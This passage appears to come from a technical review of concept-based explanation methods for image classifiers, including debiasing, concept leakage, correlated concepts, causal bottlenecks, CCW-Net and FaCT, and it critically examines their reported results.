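The idea comes from instrumental variables, a technique common in economics. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight. Poverty may affect both, so comparing smokers with non-smokers can mislead. The researcher first uses the local cigarette tax to predict how much each woman smokes, then relates birth weight to the predicted amount. If the tax is unrelated to poverty and affects birth weight only through smoking, poverty can't distort the result. The species in the bird example corresponds to the tax.

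The method has four steps:

1. Predict each concept from the species alone. The prediction is simply the average label over all training photographs of that species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photographs, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train a second network to predict the species from the concept predictions, averaging over random draws that reflect the uncertainty.
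4. Subtract each concept's average over all photographs, which removes the constant left by the hidden factor, and rank the concepts by what remains.

With linear models and normally distributed scores, steps 2 and 3 amount to ordinary sequential training with species averages in place of the original labels. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the same averages to debias TCAV.

The first test of the method used simulated data with 100 concepts whose true values were known. The ordinary procedure stayed biased however large the sample grew, and debiasing brought the estimates closer to the true values. The estimates converged to the true values only when the label and the hidden factor affected the data in separate directions. The simulation drew the hidden factor independently of the label, so it could not test the assumption that the two are independent.

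The test on real photographs used 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman combined each label with the annotator's stated certainty on a seven-step scale from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), with 0.5 for "not visible". For 112 of the concepts, a network given the photograph predicted the label better than the species average did. The ten concepts with the largest gaps were all colours, such as a purple back. Bahadori and Heckerman see this as a sign of noise or of a hidden factor, since lighting can affect both the picture and the annotator's judgement. But a photograph should also predict better whenever birds of one species really differ, as males and females often do, so the figure of 112 doesn't measure confounding.

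| Measure | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation between image-based predictions and species averages | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same, for the ten colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |
| Correct species among the five highest scores | 39.5% | 49.3% |

The correlations are weak evidence of cleaner concepts, because they compare predictions with species averages, which only the debiased model had learned to predict. The accuracy gain of almost ten points is substantial, but a simpler explanation is that the model partly learned to recognise species, since all photographs of a species share the same target values.

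Bahadori and Heckerman also used remove-and-retrain (ROAR), applied to concepts instead of pixels. They removed the lowest-ranked 10% to 95% of concepts, retrained the final predictor and divided each model's accuracy by its starting value. Removing a few concepts improved both models, and both kept decent accuracy even with 95% gone. The debiased model's relative accuracy was higher throughout. This may mean that the debiased ranking is better, or that each debiased score contains more information about the species, so fewer are needed.

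The method can improve on an annotator's label, but it may also override a correct one. In a photograph of an ivory gull, a white bird, annotators had marked the concept "green back" as "not visible", or 0.5. The method predicted 0.08, which is clearly better and close to the species average of 0.06. For a pelagic cormorant, an annotator had marked the back and upper tail as definitely green. The method predicted 0.11 and 0.16, and Bahadori and Heckerman blame the annotation on reflections. But this cormorant's black plumage has a greenish gloss, so the annotator may have been right.

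### When the hidden factor goes with the label

The independence assumption requires every class to have the same mix of lighting, backgrounds and annotators. This is doubtful even for bird images, since cormorants usually appear against water and woodpeckers against bark, and it is often false for medical images.

Suppose the true strength of the blue-whitish veil averages 0.7 in melanomas and 0.1 in harmless moles, and annotators overrate it by 0.3 whenever blue ink is nearby. If 30% of the moles in each class have ink, the class averages come to 0.79 and 0.19. Both are too high by 0.09, so the difference is still 0.6, and step 4 removes the excess. If instead 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles have ink, the averages become 0.97 and 0.13, a difference of 0.84. The method treats the extra 0.24 as part of the veil, and more photographs would make the estimate of 0.84 more precise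 without correcting it.

Having only two classes creates a further problem, because each concept's target then has just two values, one for melanoma and one for harmless moles. Apart from scale and sign, the targets for veil, streaks and pigment network are therefore identical to the diagnosis. A network trained on them would learn to predict melanoma for all three concepts, and no rule could divide the credit among them sensibly. The targets vary much more with 200 bird species, which makes birds an unusually favourable case.

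Even if the hidden factor is independent, a species average describes the typical bird, not the one in the picture. If a species has black males and brown females, and half the photographs show each sex, the target for "black" is 0.5 for every bird of that species. Averaging removes a real difference between individual birds along with the noise. An explanation of why a model classified a particular bird as it did should keep that difference.

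Two-stage debiasing is therefore worth trying when there are many classes, the members of each class look alike, and the suspected factor is about equally common in all classes. An auditor can check the last condition by labelling the factor in a sample of images. If ink is more common on melanomas, averaging by diagnosis will preserve the error.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage can occur even when every concept label is correct. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't separate them. But the concept predictor can score fur slightly above tail for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The final predictor can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

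Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even in concepts that had nothing to do with the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit pictures, then trained a network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the true labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network using the scores distinguished them 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it contains information about the digit's shape even when the answer is always no.

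The same can happen with meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues divided pictures of 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random rules applied to their pixels and treated each rule as a concept. Graded scores for 100 of these concepts predicted whether a digit was even with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for yes-or-no labels. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a bottleneck's concepts are relevant to the task.

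Leakage is especially strong when the concept list omits something the task requires. In another experiment, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were present. Mahinpei and colleagues left one concept off the list and trained the whole model jointly. The true labels of the other two concepts allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each remaining concept's score predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably represent that concept. Even with all three concepts on the list, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67.

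An additive explanation can therefore credit a listed concept with the effect of one missing from the list. Suppose a melanoma model has a concept for the veil, with a weight of 1.5, but none for ink. If ink raises the veil score from 0.6 to 0.8, the veil's contribution rises from 0.90 to 1.20, and the explanation credits the veil with 0.30 that came from ink. Only a change to the input, such as drawing ink on the mole, would reveal this error.

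Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method that makes the internal representations of concepts uncorrelated, but they could still predict each concept from the representation of another. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as a number and its square do when the number is distributed symmetrically around zero.

### Joint, sequential and independent training

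How much leakage the model can exploit depends on what each of its parts learns from:

| Training | Concept predictor learns from | Final predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Concept labels and task labels | Predicted concept scores |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Predicted concept scores |
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels |

Joint training minimises the task error plus λ times the concept error. The concept predictor can therefore reduce the task error by adding useful information to the scores, and a small λ penalises this only slightly. In the experiment with the missing concept, the jointly trained model stayed above 90% accuracy for every λ up to 0.1, although the two true labels alone allowed only 75%. A large λ lowered the accuracy considerably.

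Sequential training removes this reward because it trains the concept predictor before using the task labels. But the predictor's concept scores still contain accidental information that the final predictor can learn to use, as in the 69% accuracy on odd and even digits, which came from sequential training. Two-stage debiasing lacks even this protection, because it computes its concept targets from the task labels.

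Independent training gives the final predictor only correct yes-or-no labels, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the scores. But if it receives graded scores when in use, some contamination still reaches the output. In the example above, a veil score of 0.8 instead of 0.6 adds 0.30 to the output, however the weight of 1.5 was learned.

Yes-or-no concepts, also called hard concepts, are a stricter constraint. If the model rounds each score at 0.5, then 0.6 and 0.8 both become 1, and ink no longer changes the veil's contribution. But if ink raises another mole's veil score from 0.4 to 0.6, the contribution jumps from 0 to 1.50. Rounding therefore removes most small leaks but introduces a few large errors. Sinha and Zhang's survey mistakenly reports that hard concepts leak more than graded ones.

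Havasi and colleagues sample yes-or-no concepts according to their predicted probabilities and average the final predictions. This makes little difference to an additive explanation. The average of many weighted sums of zeros and ones is the weighted sum of the probabilities, so a linear layer's average score is the same as if it had received the probabilities directly. Any protection for the score itself comes from training the layer on true labels.

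Hard concepts usually lower accuracy, for two reasons that Havasi and colleagues try to address. First, the list of concepts may lack information the task needs, so they add a side channel, a set of yes-or-no concepts that the model learns without concept labels. Second, ordinary predictors treat concepts separately, so they can give some probability to an animal with both fur and scales. To address this, they predict the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. They report that this improves both the concept predictions and the results of correcting concepts by hand.

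The side channel makes the explanation incomplete, but openly so. It acts like the remainder in an additive explanation, whereas leakage hides the remainder inside the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues also measure how much of the relevant information the named concepts hold:

completeness = information about the label in the concepts ÷ information about the label in the concepts and the image together

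A value of 1 means that the concepts contain everything relevant, and a low value means that the list needs more concepts.

They also point out a symptom of leakage. Correcting a wrong concept by hand should normally improve the model's predictions. If setting "fur" to its true value often makes them worse, the score probably carried other information, which the correction erased.

### Concepts that stand in for each other

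None of these training schemes ensures that the concept predictor relies on the concept itself. If two concepts nearly always occur together, a predictor can learn one and use it to predict both. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited a bird's bill out of a photograph, and the model still made confident predictions about the bill. For two of the concepts, its predictions were confident even with the whole head missing.

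To study the effect in a controlled setting, they generated pictures of six kinds of 3D shape and varied how often two of them appeared together. They tested each network on pictures where the shapes appeared independently of one another. Accuracy on the icosphere (a many-sided ball) began to fall when its correlation with the torus (a ring) reached about 0.9, while accuracy on the torus was unaffected. With less training data, the fall began at lower correlations. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere.

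Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this failure, because test images usually have the same correlation as the training images. Heidemann and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy on images where both concepts are present or both are absent with accuracy on images where only one is present. On bird images, the difference in accuracy was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs. This check doesn't require editing images, but it does require enough images with only one of the two concepts.

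Failing to learn one concept can also lower accuracy on others. When cubes always appeared with cones, the network learned cones but not cubes, and its accuracy on cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders varied independently. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 18.3 percentage points. It didn't help with cubes, because the separate networks learned from the same pictures, in which cubes and cones still appeared together.

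The second remedy, loss weighting, makes an error count more when only one of the two concepts is present:

| Concept | Correlation with the other concept | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, weighted loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
| Icosphere | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

The clinic's photographs show why this works. Of the 1,000 moles, 20 have only a veil and 80 have only ink, and the correlation between veil and ink is 0.73. If each of these 100 exceptions counts nine times, the weighted totals are 180 moles with a veil and ink, 180 with only a veil, 720 with only ink, and 720 with neither, so the correlation is zero. Weighting keeps all 1,000 photographs, while discarding photographs until the four groups were equal in size would leave only 80.

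But the 20 photographs of a veil without ink now have as much influence as the 180 with both, so anything else those 20 have in common gains influence too. Weighting also can't help when the correlation is perfect, because there are no exceptions to weight. Heidemann and colleagues tested weighting on one correlated pair at a time and note that real collections contain many. Weights that reduce the correlation between veil and ink could strengthen the one between veil and hair.

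### Whether the predictor looks at the right region

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether concept predictors use the part of the image where the concept is. They measured this in three ways:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept score that an adversary can cause by altering only pixels outside the concept's region.
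- Locality intervention is the largest difference in a concept's score between real images that have the same true label for it.
- Locality masking compares the average change in the score from covering the concept's own region with the change from covering another concept's region.

The table shows masking results for bird photographs and for everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls. The concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, and the probabilistic model adds uncertainty to such vectors. The label-free model takes its concepts from a language model instead of human annotators.

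| Model | Birds: own region covered | Birds: other region covered | Scenes: own region covered | Scenes: other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For birds, which part was covered made almost no difference. The low number for the concept's own region is partly expected, because most listed concepts are absent from any one bird and covering an absent concept should change nothing. The number for other regions is more worrying, because it should be close to zero but is nearly as large. Some of the change may come from the black patches, which were not in the training images, though average-coloured patches gave similar results.

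The labels may explain much of this. Koh and colleagues, who selected these 112 bird attributes, gave all photographs of a species the same label for each attribute, based on a majority vote among them. A network that recognises the species from the head can then get the tail colour right without using the tail. Training on species averages, as in two-stage debiasing, also encourages networks to infer attributes from the species.

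Results with artificial shapes suggest that correlations in the data matter too. Raman and colleagues drew triangles and squares at fixed positions, choosing each shape independently. In the basic seven-layer network, covering a shape changed its concept score by 0.500, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.052. The network's score for a shape therefore depended mostly on that shape, although the network got the worst possible score, 1.0, on the adversarial measure. That measure is a poor guide to ordinary errors because an adversary may use pixel patterns that no photograph contains.

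Raman and colleagues see promise in the concept embedding and probabilistic models because they lowered the adversarial score to 0.724 and 0.635. But the masking results suggest otherwise. In the concept embedding model, covering the right shape changed the score by 0.380 and covering a wrong one changed it by 0.355, so the model distinguished the two far less well than the basic network did.

Early stopping, a penalty on large weights and training on adversarial images did little, and none brought the adversarial score below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. More varied training data helped more. When the training set included half of the possible concept combinations instead of a quarter, the locality intervention measure fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds and scenes. This agrees with the results on loss weighting, which also depends on examples in which concepts appear separately.

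### Arranging the concepts by cause

An ordinary concept bottleneck model lets every concept contribute directly to the output. If smoking causes lung cancer and coughing merely accompanies it, the final layer may give weight to both. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) instead arranges the concepts in a causal graph and computes each one from its direct causes. Unlike DiConStruct, which builds such a graph to imitate a trained network, this model uses the graph to make its own predictions.

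An algorithm proposes the graph from correlations in the data. When the data don't determine an arrow's direction, the method asks a language model with access to relevant documents ten times whether the link is causal and which way it runs, then uses the most common answer. On simulated data about proteins, where the true graph has 17 arrows, this reduced the number of wrong arrows from 17 to 7. On simulated weather data, where the true graph has 66 arrows, the number stayed at 22. Both graphs are well-known benchmarks that may have appeared in the language model's training text, so a new problem could be harder.

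Each concept is a weighted sum of its causes, but another network chooses new weights for every image. That network receives hidden vectors computed from the image, one per concept. Accuracy stayed close to that of a network without concepts:

| Task | Network without concepts | Linear bottleneck | Causal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open, in portraits | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
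| Collapsed lung, in chest x-rays | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Shortness of breath, simulated patients | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| The same, with some concepts removed | 71.0% | 56.0% | 70.8% |

In the last row, the model kept its accuracy after losing concepts, which De Felice and colleagues present as a strength. It is also a warning for anyone who wants faithful attributions, because the missing information must have reached the output through the hidden vectors. The weights can therefore depend on information outside the listed concepts. The causal graph limits which concepts can receive credit, but not what determines how much credit they receive.

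The graph lets a user block a path completely. De Felice and colleagues built an artificial hiring task in which attractiveness affected the decision only through a concept called "qualified". When they held that concept fixed, attractiveness had a causal effect of 0.0% on the decision, compared with 21.9% in the linear bottleneck. The effect is zero by design, because the graph contains no other path from attractiveness to the decision.

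Another test was to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. Every odd digit was green in training, and every even digit was green in testing. The algorithm drew a link between colour and the answer, which the language model correctly removed. The causal bottleneck, like all the other models, still failed on the test digits because the part that predicts concepts from the image had learned to rely on colour. When De Felice and colleagues replaced the predicted number with the true one, the causal bottleneck's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

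The corrected graph therefore fixed the step from concepts to answer but not the step from image to concepts. Loss weighting could not have fixed that step either unless someone had first added odd digits in other colours to the training set, which contained none.

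## Training concept layers so that credited concepts drive the output

The rest of a model can use a concept predictor's scores in unintended ways even when the predictor is accurate. One example is concept leakage, where the output may depend partly on the small scores of absent concepts.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, built a model of this kind for a self-driving car. The car's planner scores each possible path and follows the highest-scoring one. Kenny and colleagues replaced the trained planner's last layer with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer, and left the rest of the planner's parameters unchanged. The concepts in this concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) describe situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny and colleagues call its explanations causally faithful because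 the new scoring layer receives only concept scores.

During tests, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped. When the team took the cone away, the car still braked in the same place. This ruled out the cone but did not confirm the displayed reason, since something else at that spot could have caused both the braking and the peak. The classifier also had a precision of only 23%, so most of its detections were wrong. Yet in an online study of 120 people, those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed much less with the driver's original theories than those who saw generic explanations.

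The design guarantees that the concept scores together determine the decision, but the displayed concept may not. In November 2026, Rountree and colleagues released a redesigned wrapper, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), with a way to measure this gap and training losses meant to close it.

### A head in which absent concepts add nothing

CCW-Net also keeps a trained network frozen and replaces its last layer. A small encoder converts the activations just before that layer into one vector (a list of numbers) per concept. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent the form the concept takes, such as whether a left turn is sharp or gentle. A squashing function keeps every length below 1 (a length of 3 becomes 0.9), and the concept loss trains the lengths towards 1 for present concepts and 0 for absent ones.

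The head, which computes the output, is an attention layer. For each output, it gives the concepts weights that depend on the vectors and add up to 1, then sums the weighted vectors. The calculation adds no constants to the vectors, so a vector of zeros contributes nothing to the sum.

Setting a concept to zero can change the other concepts' weights, because each weight is a concept's attention strength divided by the total. Suppose a mole has both a veil and ink, with values of 2 and 1 and an attention strength of 3 each. Leaving out the head's final step, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Zeroing the ink vector lowers its strength to 1, not 0, because attention strengths are exponentials and e⁰ = 1. Ink keeps a weight of 0.25, the veil's weight rises to 0.75, and the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The output is unchanged even though ink's term was 0.5, so the architecture alone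 doesn't ensure that a concept's term matches its effect on the output.

### The four losses

The losses compare the head's output before and after changes to the concept vectors. Let h(all) be the output with every vector as the encoder produced it, and h(none) the output with every vector at zero. For concept j:

total = h(all) − h(none)

aloneⱼ = h(only j) − h(none)

swapⱼ = h(all, with j's vector swapped) − h(all)

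The swap replaces the vector with one for the opposite label. For each training input, Rountree and colleagues compute four penalties:

| Loss | Formula | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | sum of swapⱼ² over absent concepts | Absent concepts have no effect |
| Sufficiency | (h(none) + sum of aloneⱼ over present concepts − target)² | Present concepts suffice for the right output |
| Independence | (total − sum of aloneⱼ over all concepts)² | Contributions add up |
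| Presence | sum over present concepts of max(0, \|total\|/k − \|aloneⱼ\|)² | Each of the k present concepts has at least an equal share |

For tasks with several outputs, squared vector lengths replace squares, and vector lengths replace absolute values. Each of the four penalties has a weight of 0.1 in training, while the ordinary task and concept losses have a weight of 1.

In the example above, the veil alone gives 1.5 and the ink alone gives 0.75. These sum to 2.25, but together the two concepts give 1.5, so the independence loss is 0.75² = 0.56. Fixed attention weights would remove this error, and the loss pushes the head towards behaving as if its weights were fixed. The presence loss is zero because both concepts reach the equal share of 0.75.

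The presence loss prevents a few concepts from taking all the credit, a fault that Chen and colleagues call bias-interpreting. But when contributions have the same sign and add up, they can all reach an equal share only if they are equal. The loss therefore pushes a head that would otherwise rely 90% on the veil and 10% on ink towards relying on both equally. The head's explanation may still be accurate, but the split partly reflects the loss rather than the evidence in the photographs.

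### Where the counterfactual vectors come from

The necessity loss uses the vector that an absent concept would have if it were present in the input. This vector can't be observed, so Rountree and colleagues generate it with a flow, a network that turns random numbers into realistic samples. They first train the wrapper for ten epochs without the new losses, then train the flow to model each concept's vector given the input and the concept's label. To produce the counterfactual vector, they flip the label and sample from the flow. Because the encoder keeps changing during training, they refit the flow every ten epochs.

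These samples are extrapolations, because the flow was never trained on that input with the opposite label. A more basic problem is that no head can satisfy the necessity, independence and presence losses all at once. Suppose ink adds 0.6 to the output of every marked mole. On an unmarked mole, the necessity loss swaps in a vector for "ink present" and penalises the rise of 0.6. But the altered vectors look like those of a marked mole, for which the independence and presence losses together require ink to add its share to the output.

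This conflict need not arise in the two tasks Rountree and colleagues used to test the losses, because every absent concept there is incompatible with a present one. For example, switching on "dive" while "climb" stays on creates a combination that no real input has, so the other losses don't constrain it. The losses haven't been tested on concepts that can occur together, such as veil and ink. A safer version would swap one "absent" vector for another, since that really should make no difference.

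### Estimating the share of effect

In the aircraft task, a simulated aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres, and the output is its pitch and roll commands. The four concepts are lead pursuit (nose pointing ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (nose pointing behind it), climb and dive. At any time, exactly one of lead and lag pursuit is present, and exactly one of climb and dive.

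To measure the effects of individual concepts, Rountree and colleagues compare groups of test inputs whose labels differ by one switch, such as "lead, climb" and "lead, dive":

1. For a given flight situation, find similar situations in both groups.
2. Build a mixed set of concept vectors, taking some from the first group and some from the second. The climb and dive vectors always come from the same input, so no mixture has the aircraft doing both.
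3. Change one concept's vector from the first group's version to the second's and record how the output moves.
4. Average over situations and over every order of making the changes, as in Shapley sharing.

A concept's share is the size of its average effect divided by the sum of these sizes over all concepts. The active share is the total share of the concepts that are present. The estimate uses neither the flow nor the zero vectors, so training can't improve it just by exploiting them.

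In the aircraft task, a concept's effect comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same. Switching from climb to dive measures the effects of the lead and lag vectors, while switching from lead to lag measures those of climb and dive. An active share of 94.5% therefore means that when one pair switches, 94.5% of the effect passing through the other concepts goes through those that are present, not that present concepts cause 94.5% of the output. The active share is a good check for information hidden in the vectors of absent concepts, but it also rises if the lead vector carries information about climbing.

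In the driving task, a car follows a track and exactly one of "straight", "left" and "right" is present. Every switch involves the present concept and one other, so the effect measured for the present concept is the effect of switching the pair. The percentages for the two tasks therefore measure somewhat different things.

There were too few suitable comparisons for birds, so Rountree and colleagues instead set each of the 112 concepts to absent in turn and recorded how much the species scores changed.

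### Results

The ranges below are 95% intervals over ten training runs. The second column gives the active share if every concept had the same effect.

| Task | Even spread | CCW-Net with losses | CCW-Net without losses | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 50% | 94.5 ± 2.2% | 88.1 ± 4.3% | CW-Net: 50.0 ± 6.2% |
| Driving | 33% | 89.8 ± 2.5% | 87.5 ± 4.9% | CW-Net: 33.1 ± 1.6% |
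| Birds | about 6% | – | 91.3 ± 0.3% | Concept bottleneck: 41.6 ± 0.6% |

CW-Net's active shares are what an even spread would give, a problem that its scores on other measures did not reveal. Its concept predictions were right at least 90% of the time in both tasks. On aircraft control, it also scored 0.998 out of 1 on a standard measure of disentanglement, which checks whether each part of a representation encodes only one concept.

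In driving, CCW-Net's active share was lower in turns than its average. It was 98.1% on straight track but about 75% in left and right turns, where most of the remaining effect came from the absent concept "straight".

The bird result needs more caution. Neither model used the new losses, so Rountree and colleagues present it as a comparison of architectures. But they weighted the concept loss at 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the concept bottleneck model, and a low weight allows more leakage in a jointly trained bottleneck. Only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in a typical picture, so the bottleneck's 41.6% is also far above an even spread. On average, a present concept had about ten times the effect of an absent one. CCW-Net's concept accuracy of 99.6% is probably inflated, since its frozen network had already been trained on about 80% of the test images.

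### What the losses add

Most of the improvement over CW-Net comes with the new architecture. The losses add 6.4 percentage points on aircraft control and 2.3 on driving. The intervals overlap in both cases, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. A t-test based on the published means and intervals gives P values of about 0.01 for aircraft control and about 0.4 for driving, so the gain on aircraft control is probably real.

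The ablations, in which Rountree and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time, show when the losses matter. These are active shares for aircraft control:

| Set-up | With losses | Without losses |
|---|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 97.3 ± 1.1% | 89.2 ± 7.5% |
| Larger encoder, one number per concept | 69.9 ± 11.2% | 70.8 ± 11.9% |
| CW-Net's architecture | 51.7 ± 2.3% | 50.0 ± 6.2% |
| 10% of concept labels wrong | 70.4 ± 5.5% | 59.6 ± 12.2% |
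| Placebo concept added | 67.0 ± 10.8% | 0.9 ± 1.8% |

The losses gave CW-Net's architecture almost no benefit and nearly doubled its task error, from 0.122 to 0.233. They also didn't help CCW-Net when each concept was represented by one number instead of 16. A vector gives training more ways to rearrange information without losing it than a single number does.

The strongest evidence for the losses comes from adding a placebo, a concept that should have no effect. Without the losses, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the effect, so the architecture's apparent success depended on leaving such concepts off the list. The losses reduced its share to 28.2%. That is a large improvement but still a poor result, especially for auditors who list concepts because they don't know which ones matter.

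It is less clear which of the four losses accounts for the improvement. On aircraft control, each one alone gave an active share between 91.9% and 93.8%, and dropping the presence loss from the full set raised it from 97.3% to 98.0%. On driving with 16 numbers per concept, the necessity loss alone reached 77.2%, about the same as all four together (75.3%). With only one concept present at a time, there is little to add up, and the independence loss alone reached 63.9%, against 63.5% with none of the losses.

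Wrong labels reduce the active share more than missing ones. With the larger encoder and all four losses, labelling only 10% of the aircraft data lowered the active share from 97.3% to 93.3%. Labelling all of the data but getting 10% of the labels wrong lowered it to 71.6%, while accuracy on lead and lag pursuit fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. On the driving data, getting 10% of the labels wrong lowered the active share from 75.3% to 61.8%.

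A likely reason is that the vectors of absent concepts no longer shrink to zero. If 10% of labels are wrong, the best prediction for a clearly absent concept is about 0.1, so its vector keeps a length of about 0.1 and its direction can carry information. Concept accuracy hardly changes, because 0.1 is still much closer to 0 than to 1. Human concept labels could easily contain this many errors, so the active share is a better check on CCW-Net than concept accuracy.

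The active share also rose with the amount of data, from 77.2% with 5,000 aircraft samples to 92.0% with 50,000 and 98.3% with 5 million. Many medical image collections are at the lower end of that range.

### The explanation describes the new head

CCW-Net's explanations describe the replacement head, as with other concept layers added to an existing network. An auditor investigating a product already on the market can't use them to tell whether the original network relied on ink.

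Explanations differed across the ten training runs, so the original network only loosely determines them. When the aircraft was in lead pursuit and climbing, the lead vector's share of the effect averaged 62.8%, but the interval of ±16.1 points implies a standard deviation of more than 20 points between runs. Present concepts consistently mattered most, but their shares of the credit changed from run to run.

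Replacing the head can also reduce accuracy. On aircraft control, CCW-Net's task error was close to CW-Net's (0.125 against 0.122). On driving, the CCW-Net version with one number per concept had an active share of 89.8%, but its error was 0.042, 28 times CW-Net's 0.0015. A single number can indicate a left turn but can hardly show how sharp it is. With 16 numbers per concept and the larger encoder, the error fell to 0.0025, but the active share also fell, to 75.3%. Rountree and colleagues watched the driving models and found that both CW-Net and CCW-Net could complete the task, so the larger error may not matter on this track.

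Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the step from concept vectors to output. None of the four losses penalises an encoder whose veil vector responds to ink.

### Exact sums from constrained layers

Training can bring CCW-Net's contributions close to adding up but can't guarantee that they do. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) restricts the network's layers so that the contributions always add up exactly. The model also learns its own concepts, so nobody has to supply a list or labels.

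Its layers use an existing design called B-cos. B-cos layers leave out the constants that an ordinary layer adds after multiplying its input by weights, which can't be attributed to any particular input. A B-cos layer scales each set of weights to a length of 1, multiplies it by the input, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine similarity between the weights and the input. For example, if the power is 1, the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0), then the ordinary product is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. This equals the input multiplied by effective weights of (0.6, 0). Any stack of these layers can also be written as the input multiplied by a set of effective weights, which differ from image to image.

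Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take a trained B-cos network and insert a sparse autoencoder partway through. At each position in the image, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a few of its 8,192 or 16,384 learned concepts, usually between 8 and 32. The remaining layers receive only the rebuilt activations. Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild never reaches the output, so the class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. A concept's contribution is its activation times its effective weight, summed over all positions. Each concept's activation is also an exact sum over pixels, which gives a heatmap of where the concept appears.

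All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When the model labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores, and others contributed to only one. A learned list can also include concepts an auditor would not have thought of. A version trained on birds had many concepts for branches, water and other backgrounds.

Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos network reduced accuracy only slightly, by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% on birds. But the method requires a B-cos network, so an auditor would have to convert or replace an ordinary classifier before using it.

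Contributions that sum exactly to the output also don't predict what happens when a concept changes. For example, if two concepts have activations of 3 and 4 and a B-cos output has weights (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 1, so the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2 and the output is 5. Removing the second concept reduces the dot product to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls to 1.08. The drop of 3.92 is larger than the concept's contribution of 3.2 because the effective weights depend on all the concepts, so removing one changes the weights of the others.

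Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used deletion only to test how well their contributions ranked concepts. They removed concepts from most to least important and found that the class score and accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by contribution than when they used two existing measures, Saliency and Sobol indices. Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because even a reduced version required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The test also showed that a few early-layer concepts were active in every image, and that deleting them made accuracy collapse. These concepts probably represent an average image and act much like the constants that the design was meant to eliminate. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, ranking by contribution still gave the steepest drop.

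### Whether the learned concepts are understandable

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score to measure the quality of concepts without human labels. It uses DINOv2, a vision model that describes each part of an image with a vector. For every image that activates a concept, they average DINOv2's vectors over the region that the concept's heatmap highlights. The concept's consistency is the average cosine similarity between these averaged vectors for different images, with more weight on images that activate the concept strongly. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of random heatmaps.

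The subtraction matters because pictures of one class resemble each other. Random heatmaps had a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but about 0.40 within a single class, so without the subtraction, the score would favour methods that find separate concepts for each class. In the last block of a 50-layer network, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual channels.

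In one study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as more interpretable than the channels. Every participant's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with consistency, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 participants. For concepts that scored poorly when people saw only images, adding heatmaps raised the ratings, by about half a point out of five for early layers. Some of this increase is expected, because concepts selected for low ratings from one group tend to get higher ratings from another.

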